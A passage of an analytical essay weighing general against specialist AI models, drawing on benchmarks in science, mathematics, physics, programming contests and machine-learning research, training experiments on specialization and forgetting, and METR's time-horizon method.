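In experimental science, general models lead specialists by a wider margin, but the specialists in the comparison are weaker. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Scientists and doctoral students wrote the questions from published papers and their own experiments. Most of the questions require the model to read an image, such as a spectrum or a microscope photograph, and decide what conclusion it supports.

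The 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent, and the four science-specialized models averaged 25.0 percent. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 percent, compared with 29.0 percent for the best specialized model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B. All four specialized models belong to the Intern family, so the gap may reflect that family more than specialization. Han and colleagues caution that the comparison does not separate specialization from differences in size, training or settings.

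The errors suggest why training on extra scientific text might not help much. In a typical model, about a third of the errors came from reading an image imprecisely, for example taking the wrong value from a curve. Another fifth came from relying on a familiar pattern instead of the evidence, such as naming a common molecule when shown an unusual one that looked similar. Training on more chemistry text gives a model more familiar patterns, but does not necessarily make it read images more precisely.

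Han and colleagues also removed the images and asked the same questions. In only 9 percent of cases, the models responded that evidence was missing and declined to answer. The instructions asked for an answer, and the text of some questions contained useful clues, but a careful chemist would usually still ask for the missing spectrum. McCarthy criticized the expert systems of the 1980s for a similar failure to recognize their limits, and broad knowledge has not fixed the problem.

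### Mathematics from AlphaProof to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics had strong specialist systems until recently. In July 2024, two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, for a score equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof learned much as AlphaZero did. It practiced on millions of problems by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and learned from each proof that passed. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them.

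A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the next Olympiad, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. Breadth was probably not the only reason they caught up with the specialist system, because developers had by then begun to give general models the same kind of training, with rewards for correct answers to checkable problems.

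General models then moved from contest problems to research. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results by OpenAI's Astra in six areas, from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the proof after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. If Buckmaster is right, human experts contributed an important idea.

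The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies very precise estimates of how many prime numbers there are below any given size. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove it, but Anthropic reports that the model raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

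On November 20, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of their roles. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

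Alpöge gives one example of what Claude added. The proof requires repeating a construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested doing so √X times for a sum of length X, so a sum with a million terms would need a thousand repetitions. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he counted tens of such surprises.

The proof was thus a joint achievement, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found it with a less expert partner. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are less famous, but they are better evidence that a general model can do new mathematics without an expert to guide it.

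The proof's correctness is not in doubt. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes running all of the proof's 175,187 files, which contain about 17 million lines of Lean, through Lean's checker. The essential parts were also run through a second checker that other programmers wrote independently. Neither checker found an error.

Understanding the proof is harder. Written out in ordinary mathematics, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, although a version posted five days later needs only 76,000 lines of Lean. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, and that this one does not. Their objection is about the meaning of "proof", but it also bears on expertise. People expect a leading mathematician to explain a result as well as establish it, while an automatic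 checker tests only whether it is true.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison with human specialists in physics. It contains 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert in the relevant specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. Experts in neighboring specialties would take much longer, and no physicist would be equipped to attempt more than a fraction of the set.

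One problem is to calculate a quantity called the Page time in a model of a black hole. An earlier paper solved a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions and write a program to solve them, taking care at points where the equations become singular. A co-author of the earlier paper took about a day to solve the problem. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas without changing them.

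Each AI model worked alone, with software that let it write and run programs, and made one attempt at the full set with web search and another without it:

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
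| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of these answers wrong, but found on checking that the human experts had made subtle mistakes. Most of the models did about as well without web search, which suggests that they had memorized much of the physics literature. Fifty problems give only a rough measure, since 49 correct answers are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 89 percent to almost 100 percent.

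Some leakage is possible, because a few experts had used AI to help solve their own problems. But every answer is a number that is hard to guess, and the best models did well across all the specialties. This is strong evidence that one general model can match many different human specialists on well-defined calculations.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result by known techniques. Physicists also have to decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into calculations. In the researchers' experience, when models propose new problems, they focus on details that people find uninteresting. The models are also poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues say they could not measure this and that others may have had different experiences.

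### Chess, proteins and hurricanes

Stockfish's rating is roughly 750 points above Magnus Carlsen's highest. In the usual rating formula, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(750/400)) ≈ 1.3 percent

This is only an approximation, because programs' ratings come from games against other programs. General models have been far weaker at chess. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general models, but its opponent in the final, Grok 4, repeatedly gave away its queen. Newer models may play much better, but they reason by writing text, while Stockfish examines tens of millions of positions a second. To match Stockfish unaided, they would have to make up for that disadvantage.

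The type of neural network used in language models can play chess well. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one on 10 million chess games, along with evaluations of the possible moves by the chess engine Stockfish. The network had only 270 million parameters, but it reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online games against people, without searching ahead. However, it is a specialist system that can only play chess.

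The leading programs for predicting the shapes of proteins are still specialist systems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and laboratories can take months or years to determine that shape by experiment. AlphaFold 2, a specialist system, compares the chain with related chains from other species. If two positions tend to change together, they are probably close in the folded protein. The program learned to turn such clues into three-dimensional coordinates from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured. In a blind test in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scores above about 90 are comparable to experimental results.

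Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on decades of global weather records and the histories of nearly 5,000 storms. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry found that through September 6 of the 2026 season, it predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days. The specialist system was outperforming human experts who could consult it along with many other models.

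All three systems work with data other than ordinary text, namely board positions, atomic coordinates, and grids of wind and temperature. Each also had a huge supply of examples with definite answers. Chess programs can generate their own by playing. The weather records use physical simulations to fill gaps in the measurements, and AlphaFold's training data included some of its own confident predictions. Each system also has one narrow target, so its designers could devote the whole network to it and measure progress with a few numbers.

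Having many checkable examples is not enough to keep a specialist system ahead, since mathematics has them too and general models overtook AlphaProof within a year. The kind of data seems to matter more, because proofs are sequences of symbols, which language models handle well. Medicine offers some support for this. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* tests MedGemma, a small medical model from Google. It beat much larger general models on some tasks with medical images, where its advantage for its size was greatest. But general models did better on Han and colleagues' scientific questions, which also depend on images. The specialized models in that comparison were language models with extra scientific training, whereas AlphaFold was designed entirely for proteins.

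### General models that use specialist tools

A general model can run AlphaFold instead of predicting a protein's shape itself. Whether it then has expertise in protein structure depends on what else the work requires. AlphaFold gives each part of its prediction a confidence score, and a low score often means that this part of the protein has no fixed shape. A biologist would therefore be wary of designing a drug to fit there. A general model that presented the region as a promising target would lack expertise in protein structure, even though it had used AlphaFold.

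Han and colleagues' experiment shows that using tools well is a skill of its own. They gave eleven models web search and let ten of them run code as well. All eleven scored higher, but the best score rose only from 54.9 to 56.1 percent. With tools, the models corrected 708 wrong answers but got 250 wrong that they had previously answered correctly. Nearly half of the corrections came from looking up a fact. The new errors occurred most often because the model combined the new information badly with the original evidence.

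A good test would therefore include cases where the tool is wrong or does not apply. In chess such cases are very rare, so a model could copy Stockfish's moves without understanding them. Clinical tools are less reliable. One pediatrician told Spichak that it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation OpenEvidence makes. A general model that could identify these cases and overrule the tool would have some of the expertise that the tool lacks.

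The source of a general model's skill matters for predicting what it will be able to do in new fields, because it can borrow skill only from a tool that already exists or, sometimes, one it writes itself. A model that programmed a strong chess engine from scratch would still be a weak player without the engine, but it would have expertise in computer chess. No existing program can reliably predict which research projects will succeed, and nobody knows how to write one.

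### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

In most comparisons between general and specialist language models, the models differ in several ways besides specialization. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. According to the paper, this does not show that medical training is ineffective, because the models also differed in generation, scale of training and overall ability.

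Age is a particular problem for specialist models, because developers usually build them by fine-tuning an existing general model. Suppose medical training adds 5 points to a model's score, and two years of general progress add 20. A specialist based on a two-year-old model would trail the newest general model by 15 points, even though its medical training helped. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested models on real clinical text and found that most medical models did worse than general ones. The paper attributes this partly to the outdated models they were built on. The medical models had also learned mainly from published research rather than patient records.

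Specialist models can outperform general models of the same size. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, medical models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters each beat the general LLaMA-2 model of the same size on clinical reasoning. Experiments that hold the training data fixed can separate the effects of size and specialization even better.

The smallest version of MedGemma cost about one five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in its comparison, so a hospital that reads thousands of scans a day might reasonably choose it over a slightly more accurate general model. MedGemma also lost only a little general ability compared with the model it came from, so a specialist model need not be very narrow.

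Some comparisons favor the specialist system. *GastroGPT* describes a model for gastroenterology (digestive medicine). Blinded experts rated it 8.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.0 for Claude and 5.2 for GPT-4. But its developers ran the test, which used ten simulated cases, and the general models are now several generations old.

Most of these differences don't matter to a buyer. If the best general model gives better answers than the best medical one at an acceptable price, it is the better purchase. But the differences make a better result from the general model weak evidence that breadth produces expertise. Physics avoids part of this problem by comparing general models' answers with those of human specialists. It shows that the models reached expert level at these calculations, but not how much their training in other fields contributed.

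### Interesting, superhuman and general

In 2025 the AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen claimed that no performance by current AI is interesting, superhuman and general all at once. A performance is interesting if it produces something new and useful, superhuman if it is better than people can manage, and general if it reflects understanding that applies across fields. AlphaFold's predictions are interesting and superhuman, but not general. A language model that instantly writes a poem in which every word starts with "m" is superhuman and slightly general, but not interesting.

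The physics results fit the claim fairly well. Solving problems from so many specialties shows a generality no individual has, but most of the problems are routine extensions of earlier work. The Riemann proof is much harder to reconcile with the claim, because a general model produced a new proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years. According to a number theorist whom Torres cites, the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past half-century.

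A defender of the claim could reply that Alpöge supplied the interesting part. That reply is less convincing for OpenAI's October results, most of which took a single prompt. Chandra and colleagues also note that some people who prompted recent AI solutions had no formal mathematical training. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Axios that Claude's August result on the zeros showed it could do "interesting mathematical research", not only solve problems people give it.

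Another reply is that all these results are within mathematics, so they do not reflect understanding that applies across fields. This version of the claim is hard to test, because nobody can tell from a proof how broad the understanding behind it was. Most human experts would also fail this standard, since a great number theorist may know little chemistry. If "general" refers to the system that did the work, the claim was reasonable for the AI of early 2025 but is now false in mathematics. It may still hold for work that cannot be checked quickly, such as choosing which questions in physics are worth asking.

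## Training experiments on making a general model a specialist

Training experiments can separate the effect of specialization from differences in model age, size and data much better than comparisons of finished products can. Researchers either train copies of one base model in different ways and give every copy the same tests, or hold the data fixed and change the model. The main weakness is that most experiments use models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, because training many copies of a large model is expensive. The largest models may respond differently.

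### Gains and forgetting in Qwen3-8B

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, turned copies of Qwen3-8B, a general model from Alibaba, into specialists in chemistry, physics and translation between English and eight languages that have little available text. The training examples paired questions with correct answers but contained no reasoning.

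The researchers compared several ways of training on the same examples. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, while layer-selective tuning changes only the bottom 4 and top 16 layers. They tested each copy on the kinds of task it had trained on, on wider tests in the same field, and on five unrelated tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. The chemistry results were:

| Model | Trained tasks | Wider chemistry tests | Unrelated tests |
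|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| After full fine-tuning | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| After layer-selective tuning | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, a larger general model | 25.4 | 68.1 | 51.2 |

Full fine-tuning tripled the score on the trained tasks but caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on something else. Forgetting was worse in the other two fields, with the score on unrelated tasks falling from 42.2 to 16.3 after physics training and to 6.9 after translation training. With layer-selective tuning, that score fell only to 38.5 for physics and 39.1 for translation. Layer-selective tuning also improved scores on the trained tasks more than full fine-tuning did in physics, and almost as much in translation.

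The earlier one-parameter example of conflicting gradients also shows why forgetting happens. Suppose a model has learned the first field perfectly, with w = 1. If developers then train it only on the second field, w moves to −1 and the loss in the first field rises from 0 to 4, because the new training data does not penalize that increase. Developers can add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's outputs, but the penalty also limits what the model learns. When Tu and colleagues made such a penalty ten times stronger, the chemistry specialist's score on unrelated tasks rose from 30.0 to 36.1, while its score on the trained tasks fell from 39.4 to 22.4.

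The gains were also narrow. Full fine-tuning made the model much better at the 14 kinds of task involving molecules that the training covered, but neither specialist in the table improved on the wider chemistry tests. On those tests, the larger general model scored about 8 points higher than the layer-selective specialist and 10 points higher than the fully fine-tuned one.

Tu and colleagues then used each specialist as a teacher, in a process called distillation. The specialist wrote solutions to questions in its field, and the researchers kept the good ones and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on them. The students' strengths and weaknesses closely matched their teachers', with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 27 pairs of scores. The fully fine-tuned chemistry specialist was a poor teacher of reasoning, since only 9 percent of its solutions had the expected structure, compared with 92.5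 percent for the layer-selective one.

Student models trained from the layer-selective specialists beat the general model with four times as many parameters on the trained tasks in all three fields, though by only 0.3 points in physics. They also kept almost all of their unrelated skills. A small model can therefore gain specialist skill while losing little of its breadth, if its developers control how much training changes it.

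### Adding experts without overwriting the original

Another way to prevent forgetting is to leave the original parameters alone and add new ones. "Upcycling" does this by turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. In *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) started with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B. In each layer they converted, they kept the original subnetwork for general text and added two copies of it, one for law and one for biomedicine.

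They first taught the router to recognize each field from 256 examples, then trained the model on 393,000 examples per field. During legal training, only the legal copies and the routers could change. These are the average scores for Llama:

| Model | Biomedicine | Law | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 66.2 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7 | 53.9 | 51.6 |
| After upcycling | 68.4 | 69.0 | 68.8 |

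Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama worse even in the fields it was trained on. Its score on one legal test, which asks for the ruling in a cited case, rose from 52 to 76 percent, but its score on a broader test of legal knowledge fell from 68 to 46 percent. Fine-tuning did much less damage to Qwen, whose general score fell by only 3 points and whose legal average rose by almost 3. The damage depends heavily on the base model, so a result from one model may not apply to another.

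The upcycled versions of both models improved on average in both fields and on the general tests. This is good evidence that a model can become more specialized without becoming less general, but it doesn't contradict the argument from limited capacity, because upcycling adds capacity. Cao and colleagues point out that the memory needed grows with each new field. The amount of computation per token stays the same, because each token passes through only two experts per layer. They tested two fields, and it is uncertain whether a router could separate fifty as reliably, especially if many overlap.

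### One biology data set, two models

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a general model with a specialist, keeping the underlying data the same. The general model, Intern-S1-Pro, has a trillion parameters and extensive scientific training. The specialist is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that He, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Biology-Instructions*, trained to predict properties of DNA, RNA and proteins from their sequences. *Intern-S1-Pro* calls the specialist Biology-Instruction, after its data set.

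The general model, Intern-S1-Pro, did better on 17 of the 21 tasks and averaged 52.5, compared with 39.2 for the specialist, Biology-Instruction. The largest gap was in predicting the brightness of mutated versions of a fluorescent protein. On this task, where scores are rank correlations multiplied by 100, the general model scored 78.14 and the specialist scored 2.57, so the specialist's predictions were almost unrelated to the true brightness.

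*Intern-S1-Pro* attributes the advantage to the model's greater size and stronger general reasoning, which helped it learn more from the same specialist data. The comparison can't separate these two causes. Intern-S1-Pro has about 125 times as many parameters as the model it was compared with, and its developers had also rewritten the examples in more fluent language. To isolate the effect of breadth, they would also have to train a trillion-parameter model on the biology data alone.

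The fluorescence result is also weak evidence against specialists in general, because a small network built for this task scores 69 in the tables of He and colleagues. Biology-Instruction, a language model, failed to learn something a much simpler specialist system can do. The purpose-built predictors in the same tables beat Intern-S1-Pro on 18 of the 21 tasks.

Broad ability achieved very little without specialist data. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro outperformed Intern-S1-Pro on mathematics contests but averaged only 10.2 and 12.0 on the biology tasks. He et al. found that training on example questions and answers was not enough either. Llama trained only on these scored about 1 out of 100 at recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. When it was first trained on millions of raw sequences, it scored 49 after training on the same questions and answers. General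 models learn from vast amounts of text about biology, but that evidently does not teach them to read a DNA sequence.

### How practice on checkable tasks builds skill

Fine-tuning on written answers teaches a model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning lets it practice, and it works best on checkable tasks, whose results a computer can score automatically and quickly. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, used it to train a general model from Nvidia for programming contests. Each round has four steps:

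1. The model writes 16 programs for each of 64 problems, or 1,024 programs in total.
2. A computer runs every program on the problem's tests. A program that earns full credit gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the same problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

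In the standard version of this method, the strength of the adjustment depends on

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 programs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful program gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one passes, it gets +3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. Comparing programs within a group removes the need for a second network to evaluate them, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) explains.

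If all 16 programs pass or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

This is almost 100 percent when p is 0.5, 15 percent when p is 0.01, and under 2 percent when p is 0.001. Practice therefore works best on problems the model can sometimes solve. General training helps the model reach that point, and harder problems become useful for practice as the model improves.

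With this method, a model may write 200,000 tokens of reasoning and code and receive a single 0 or 1 at the end, with no direct information about which steps were good. Over many attempts, useful habits such as testing a program on small cases appear more often in successes than in failures, so training gradually strengthens them. In mathematics, the reward can come from comparing the final answer with a known one or from running a proof checker.

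Ficek and colleagues' smaller model gained more from fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions than from reinforcement learning. They tested it on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students with a maximum score of 600. It started at 130 points. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger general model, raised this to 280, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 291. Submitting up to 50 programs per problem and revising them after seeing the scores brought the total to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of about 438. Without the fine-tuning stage, reinforcement learning raised the model's score by only about 19 points in 30 rounds. These were short runs on a small model, so they do not show what longer reinforcement learning could achieve.

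### From o1-ioi to o3 and back

People often cite OpenAI's experience with the same contest as an argument for general models. In 2024 the company entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model tuned for programming contests. The system generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, then used a hand-designed procedure to group them and choose which to submit.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) later tested o3, a more general model, on the same problems. The model beat o1-ioi and passed the gold-medal threshold with only 1,000 programs per problem and no hand-designed procedure for the contest. During training, o3 had learned to check its faster program against a slow but simple solution that it also wrote, which replaced part of what the engineers had built.

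This fits Sutton's "bitter lesson" well but is weaker evidence that breadth produces expertise. The tested version of o3 was a later, general model with more recent training data, and it had learned much of its skill through large-scale reinforcement learning, including on programming.

Later systems used contest strategies again. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems with OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b. They generated many programs, grouped them by behavior and ranked the groups. In 2026 Ficek and colleagues built a competition version of a much larger Nvidia model and ran it on that year's IOI problems under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. It scored 535 points, more than the best human's 498.

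The specialist system clearly outperformed human specialists, but its lead over general models is less certain. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, the general model GLM 5.2 earned 66 percent of the points, while the large Nvidia model, fine-tuned for contests in general, earned 51 percent. No general model took the 2026 test under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether GLM 5.2, using the same submission strategy, would have beaten the specialist system.

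### How far the gains carry

Practice at chess does little for a person's schoolwork. For AI models, practice at mathematics carries over to programming surprisingly well. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same method and the same number of prompts. They varied only the subject of the prompts and the source of the reward, which was either an automatic check of the answer or a second model trained to predict human preferences. Two of the copies compare with the base model as follows:

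| Test | Base model | Mathematics, automatic check | Conversation, preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Hard mathematics contests (AIME) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The mathematics prompts contained almost no programming, yet training on them raised the programming score by 24 points. Training on conversation, without reference answers, did about as well in both mathematics and programming. But on open-ended requests, mathematics training led to only about half the score that conversation training did. A checker rewards a correct final answer and ignores whether the rest of the response is useful. Mathematics training also brought no gain in graduate-level science, where the two copies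 differ by only about 11 questions out of 198, which could be chance.

Gains this broad may not mean that the models learned much new about each field. In a separate run, training on 1,000 conversation prompts produced most of the improvement in mathematics and programming. That is far too few to teach either subject, so the training probably made the model better at using knowledge it already had. This kind of improvement should carry over to many fields, but it happens only once. Practicing mathematics itself helped most clearly on the hardest contest problems, and even there it added less than 3 points. Yin and colleagues used small models and short runs, so the experiment cannot show whether the much deeper skill from months of practice would also carry over.

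Transfer between closely related tasks is less surprising. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved a small model's results within each category of puzzle tested, including by 11.7 percentage points in algebra and 6.3 in arithmetic.

The training method affects a model's other skills. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities, while models fine-tuned on written solutions often got worse at tasks that did not require reasoning. Reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of a few relevant words, while fine-tuning also changed those of many irrelevant ones. This is probably because in reinforcement learning a model practices on its own attempts, which are already close to how it normally writes. Yin and colleagues saw a similar contrast,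 with fine-tuning on 5,000 written mathematics solutions lowering their model's graduate-level science score from 43 to 10 percent.

Some researchers have tried to extend the method to fields without automatic checkers. *RLPR* (2025) has a model reason about a question, then rewards it according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer. This works when an answer can be worded in many ways, but someone still has to know a good answer. A laboratory choosing between five research projects, for example, has no reference answer.

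### Whether generality pays

Even if a specialist system is better, it may not be worth building. Economically, that depends on whether one general model costs less to develop and use than a set of specialist systems that do the same tasks equally well. Specialists can be smaller, and each is easier to build than a system that does everything. A general model needs no new development when an unexpected task comes up, takes requests in ordinary language, and avoids the cost of coordinating many systems.

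Fine-tuning makes specialist models cheaper to build because they can share the cost of a general base model. Suppose adapting a small model to one task costs $1 million and it answers each request for 0.1 cents, while an equally good general model charges 1 cent. The specialist saves 0.9 cents per request and recovers its cost after about 111 million requests, which makes it a reasonable investment for a search company but a poor one for most hospitals.

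With specialist training, a small model can match a much larger one that lacks it. After such training, the smaller Nvidia model, which uses 3 billion parameters for each token, earned 48.5 percent of the points on single attempts at the 2025 IOI problems. The larger model, which uses 55 billion, earned 45.5 percent before specialist training.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI need not be a single general agent. He expected AI to automate more and more of AI development, producing a growing range of services for particular tasks. One of these services would develop new ones. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including learning new tasks on demand.

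Developers have since built general models that handle many of these tasks themselves, so Drexler underestimated how much one trained model could cover. But his claim was mainly about what is necessary, and general models do not refute it. Companies also sell these models as services and connect them to specialist tools such as search engines and chess programs, much as he described.

Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia, in *Does one large model rule them all?*, made a more testable forecast in 2023. They predicted that specialized AI systems would dominate well-defined, high-value work, while general models would handle the long tail of less valuable, less clearly specified tasks. They gave four main reasons:

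- Valuable work rewards small improvements in quality, which come from adapting a system to the job.
- Developers can more easily use customers' feedback to adjust a specialized system.
- Companies will not share their private data with the makers of general models.
- Large models are expensive to adapt.

Raghu and colleagues' forecast has held up well for self-driving cars, their main example, which still rely on systems built for driving. It has held up less well for coding assistants, which they listed among the most valuable uses, because leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code run on general models. They could reply that Claude Code is a specialized system, since its makers surrounded the model with software for editing and testing programs. But they expected developers who found weaknesses in the general model to replace or supplement it with specialized AI components, and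 Claude Code still relies mainly on the general model. Private data has not reliably been an advantage either, since GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT at answering questions about company reports.

The forecast also treats specialist and general models as competitors, but some developers now use specialist models to build general ones. Tu and colleagues describe how the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Omni each trained specialist models in separate fields, then distilled their skills into one general model for customers. The developers still pay for specialist training in each field.

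## Tests of skill at machine-learning research

Developers can train a model to be very skilled at tasks that a computer can score, but a computer can score only some of the work in machine-learning research. It can measure a program's speed within minutes, but a laboratory may need a year to learn that a research question was not worth asking.

Suppose a researcher wonders whether a model learns mathematics faster if its training starts with easy problems. The work has four parts:

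| Part | In this example | What a computer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding that the order of problems is worth studying at all | Almost nothing in advance |
| Designing experiments | Choosing which models to train, on which problems and how many times | Whether the plan fits the budget and has enough runs to detect an effect of a given size |
| Writing and running code | Programming the training runs and fixing them when they crash | Whether the code works, and how fast or accurate the result is |
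| Interpreting results | Deciding whether the easy problems helped or something else did | The statistics, but not whether the conclusion follows from them |

Coding is the only part of machine-learning research that can be checked from start to finish, and most tests focus on it. The other parts depend on research judgment, often called research taste, which is skill at making choices that can't be checked quickly. Good judgment saves computing power. A researcher who gets useful results from one experiment in ten has to run twice as many to learn as much as a researcher who gets them from one in five.

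### Early tests of research engineering

Four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 tested AI agents mainly on work that a computer or a detailed marking scheme could score:

| Benchmark | Task | Early result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solve seven engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster | Agents scored four times as high as human experts with two hours per problem, but half as high with 32 hours |
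| MLE-bench | Enter 75 past contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build accurate models | The best agent earned a medal in 17 percent |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code | The best agent scored 21 percent; on three of the papers, doctoral researchers scored 41 percent and the best model 27 percent |
| MLRC-Bench | Invent better methods for seven problems from research competitions | The best agent closed 9 percent of the gap between a basic method and the top human entry |

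The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the pattern in RE-Bench as typical of its time, with agents doing better than experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones. The agents quickly found the obvious improvements, while people kept finding new ones.

These scores are too old to show what current models can do. By January 2026, the agent ML-Master 2.0 had earned medals in 56 percent of the MLE-bench contests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists newer cases in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model and using a weak model to train a stronger one. In all these cases, the agent had a fixed metric to improve and could measure its progress after every attempt.

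### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to put such results on a scale people can understand. The usual version, the 50 percent horizon, measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, not by how long the model takes.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve for each model that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the details for a set of 228 software tasks that METR used until May 2026. Software engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours would average four. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and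 used a value supplied by an expert.

The curve has the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time and p is the model's chance of success, so p / (1 − p) gives the odds of success. α and β are fitted to the model's results. Each doubling of t lowers the left side by β. The chance of success is 50 percent when both sides are zero, which happens at t = 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths:

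| Human time | Successes | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 of 10 | 9 |
| 4 hours | 6 of 10 | 1.5 |
| 16 hours | 2 of 10 | 0.25 |

Each fourfold increase in length divides the odds by 6. Since a fourfold increase is two doublings, β is ln(6)/2, or 0.896. At one hour, log₂(t) is zero, so α is ln(9), or 2.197. The time horizon is therefore 2^(2.197/0.896), about 5.5 hours.

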